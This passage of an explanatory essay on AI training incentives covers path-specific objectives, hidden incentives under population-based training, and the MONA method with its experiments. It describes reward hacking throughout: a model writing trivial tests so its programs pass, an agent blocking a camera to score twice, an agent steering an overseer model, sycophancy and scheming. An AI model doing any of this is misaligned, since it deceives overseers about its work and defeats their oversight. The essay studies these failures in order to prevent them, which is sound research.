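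The calculation needs an estimate of how the delicate variable would have developed by default. Designers can simulate a default policy, assume a typical pattern of change, or hold the variable at its starting value. Over several steps, experimental data can't supply the estimate without further assumptions. An early post affects how often someone returns, which affects both their later clicks and their later opinions. The method has to count the effect on clicks and leave out the effect on opinions, but the data don't separate the two.

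The method is also safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Suppose the posts that most interest someone also radicalise them. The system would show those posts for their immediate appeal and radicalise the person without having any incentive to do so. According to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, a single bad example can show that a variable is unstable, but stability seems hard to prove.

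### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that could improve their scores by changing their own future input data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't respond to it, and revealed if the learner does. Their experiments show that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the goal stays the same.

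In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every round adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the first number's variance, for a total of about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it does this, which is steering in the sense used for performative prediction.

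In the other test, the agent plays a game adapted from the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and on its choice in the previous round, which it can't see.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is therefore the better strategy for any γ above 0.5, while an agent with a γ of 0 should defect. In this game, cooperation stands for any investment in the agent's own future, such as changing a user's tastes now to get more clicks later. It is the unwanted behaviour here, so an agent passes the test by defecting.

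Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though each still learned only from its immediate results.

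One reason is that selection happens after several rounds, so it favours learners whose earlier choices raised their later rewards. But learners failed even when selection took place after every round and looked only at the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it scores 0, while a steady defector scores −0.5. A company that regularly replaces its weaker models with copies of its best ones could create the same pressure, even if it trains every model on immediate clicks.

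Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, sometimes failed by cooperating, even without selection. With γ set to 0, the agent estimated each action's average immediate reward, and it chose an action at random 10% of the time. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In the full set, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and only from a specially arranged starting point. Without that arrangement, it always learned to defect.

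This failure comes from ignoring causality. If both previous choices were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats itself, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. The agent's habit is a confounder because it influences both the previous choice and the present one. A short-sighted agent that mistakes the higher reward for an effect of cooperating can end up behaving like a far-sighted one. Like Ashton's dog, it would have avoided the mistake if it could see its last action, because defecting earns more in both rows of the table.

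The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It also kept every Q-learning run from becoming mostly cooperative.

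Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender. The simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and to use the service more if they liked that topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. Adding context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. As the copies of the environment drifted apart, a recommender that suited one user population may no longer have suited the next.

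Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran this simulation with path-specific objectives, selecting recommenders by how they would have scored if users' interests had developed by default. Three versions of the method reduced the change in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more of it in the end. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and removing a recommender's incentive to cause such changes can't prevent all of them.

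### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A path-specific objective requires designers to name the variables that need protection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't. Its name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent maximises the discounted sum of all the rewards to come. A MONA agent maximises only

reward now + approval now

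The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer might be a person, a team or another model. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps in a long plan, but only if the overseer expects them to help.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. Typically, the system first weakens the evaluation and then collects the reward in a later step. Overseers may not recognise such a plan from any single action.

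The theorem behind MONA uses the graph test for control incentives. For an ordinary agent, arrows run from each action through the states that follow to every later reward:

action → state → next state → … → later reward

All those rewards are part of the agent's score, so it can have a control incentive over every state and reward from then on. In MONA, the score for an action includes only the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can have a control incentive over those two and the immediate state, but not over any later state or reward. The theorem doesn't rule out an incentive to control the approval, so an agent could still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action will turn out well.

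### Writing its own tests

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a solution. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but it was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program and received a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

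Under ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforces the tests the model wrote before it. The model learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer. For example, if the problem was to count items in a list, it might test only an empty list and then submit a program that always returns 0. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it hadn't seen.

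MONA used the same rewards, except that the program's reward no longer affected the test-writing step. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the unseen tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and confirmed that the MONA model had tried the reward hack during training without adopting it.

One artificial feature may have affected the results. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly changed what the model tried during training.

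The reason MONA worked here is also unclear. In episode 43 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2025), Filan pointed out that easy tests can be as correct as hard ones, so an overseer who checks only correctness gives the model no reason to avoid easy tests. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, answered that the scoring model probably gives thorough tests slightly higher scores even without instructions to do so. The team hadn't tried an overseer that judged correctness alone. Short-sighted training removes the reward for setting up a hack, but it doesn't itself favour better tests. Something else has to, such as the overseer's scoring or the tendencies the model had before this training.

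Ordinary training and MONA differed in a similar way in the second experiment, a loan application task in which the model was supposed to ignore part of the information.

### Camera Dropbox

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows plans of more than two steps. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

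The approval came from the value function of an agent that already behaved as intended. With it, a fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone, but the agent began to block the camera as the researchers lengthened the horizon. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons produced good behaviour without reward hacking. As in the three-state example, a middle range of horizons can work when both extremes fail.

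Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this near-perfect approval with one closer to what a real overseer would give. Heath trained two simple models to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to reward hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The first two rows of the table come from the original team's released data for neural-network agents. The third is Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

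| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and Heath ran most settings just once. The agent failed at the task most of the time, and one that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover how to push in a second. Heath acknowledges that weak training may explain the absence of reward hacking. The result doesn't show whether MONA stays safe with a learned overseer, since longer training could lead to either good behaviour or reward hacking.

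### Where the approval comes from

Approval protects against multi-step reward hacking only if it doesn't depend on what the agent's actions actually achieve. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
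| The overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be to the agent | Excludes plans the overseer can't understand |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a reward hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack |
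| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Allows any reward hack that also works in the simulation |
| The real result | Same as ordinary training |

In one test of a version of the fourth method, a frozen model finished the task after the agent's first step, and the result served as the overseer's approval. The agent quickly learned to influence what the frozen model did next, and the reward hacking returned. The agent was still short-sighted, but the approval gave it credit for later effects.

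The same can happen less visibly when a person approves an action because they expect a good result. Lindner agreed with Filan that this is a central problem in designing approval and said his team had no general solution.

### What short-sightedness costs

An agent that relies on its overseer's foresight will miss good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it.

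Filan doubts that this move is a good example, because the experts found it strange but took it seriously. He thinks some openings invented by Go programs are better examples, and that human players can often understand even those by looking about ten moves ahead. If so, the overseer might need only a little help to approve of many surprising ideas.

MONA can at least improve on imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfect MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval for each action equals the total later reward the expert would collect after it. At every step, the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert carried on from there, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice. Lindner expects the gain to be large in practice because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. For example, he often recognises good research proposals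 that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

It is unknown how far a system trained on a person's approval can surpass that person. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the source of approval. In 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it for the systems of the time. They thought companies could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that MONA's loss of performance would be worthwhile only once companies could no longer do so.

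### Hacking in a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this because such programs are long. Sycophancy also takes only one step when a chatbot flatters the user in a single reply and is rated immediately. Much of RLHF already treats each reply as a separate task, so it is short-sighted in the way MONA requires, but this has not prevented sycophancy.

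Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can detect single-step reward hacking more easily than multi-step reward hacking, because one step gives an agent fewer opportunities and keeps it in familiar situations. This depends on the size of a step. A step might be one reply or a program with thousands of lines, and a long step can contain an entire scheme. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but for a very capable agent, that step could be too small for efficient work.

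### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training need not make a system safer. To win approval for actions with good long-term effects, an agent may have to learn to predict those effects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in the extreme case where the approval exactly equals the best achievable future reward, the best MONA agent behaves as well as the best ordinary agent. It must then choose actions that fit a long plan, even though its training rewards one step at a time. Language models similarly learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

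An agent that can plan might also acquire long-term goals of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes this more likely, even if the training episodes are short. Control incentives can't rule out such goals, because they describe what training rewards, not what the trained agent will pursue. MONA's developers accept that it removes a reason for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

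The developers can't prove that a shorter horizon is always safer. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, the most possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Similar luck could lead a short-sighted agent to take the first step of a reward hack, if that step happened to earn approval for another reason. The developers consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

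Ngo also argued that overseers can make the same mistakes when forecasting results as when judging real ones. Filan describes Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book. After the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book and expects it to sell well, but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer approves the paragraph, which rewards the first step of a harmful plan.

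Lindner conceded that such a plan could be optimal under MONA but thought that training was unlikely to find it, because each step would have to look better to the overseer than an honest alternative, without being reinforced by the final reward. Filan replied that overseers are most at risk when their foresight is moderately good, because they may correctly predict the attractive result but not how the agent will reach it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve the first step, and one who foresees the whole plan will reject it. Lindner thought this combination was rare, except with tools such as prediction markets. None of the experiments tested an overseer against a much more capable agent, so they provide little evidence on who is right.

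### Foresight or hindsight?

MONA uses approval given before anyone has seen the results, whereas RLHS, the method of Liang and colleagues, first shows raters a simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging in hindsight makes multi-step reward hacking possible again, as their frozen model also did. For future superhuman systems, they recommend combining foresight with other methods that guard against single-step reward hacking.

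The two methods were designed for different failures. The chatbot that lied about a television's resolution needed only one step to do so, and simulated hindsight helped because the simulator hadn't been given the false claim.

That advantage arose in the shop because the judge's information didn't come from the chatbot. Waiting for the purchase wasn't necessary, since an overseer who had read the product details could have forecast the value of the sale just as well beforehand.

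Hindsight is more useful when people forecast badly but can check results soon afterwards, and the system cannot affect the check, as with a purchase that has a clear requirement. Foresight is safer when a system acts over many steps and can alter the tests, sensors or people used to judge it later, as in Camera Dropbox.

Personal advice given over months or years is hard to evaluate, whether an overseer predicts its effects or waits to see them. An overseer can't predict well how a conversation about someone's career or marriage will affect them, and by the time the results are known, the chatbot may have changed what that person considers a good result.
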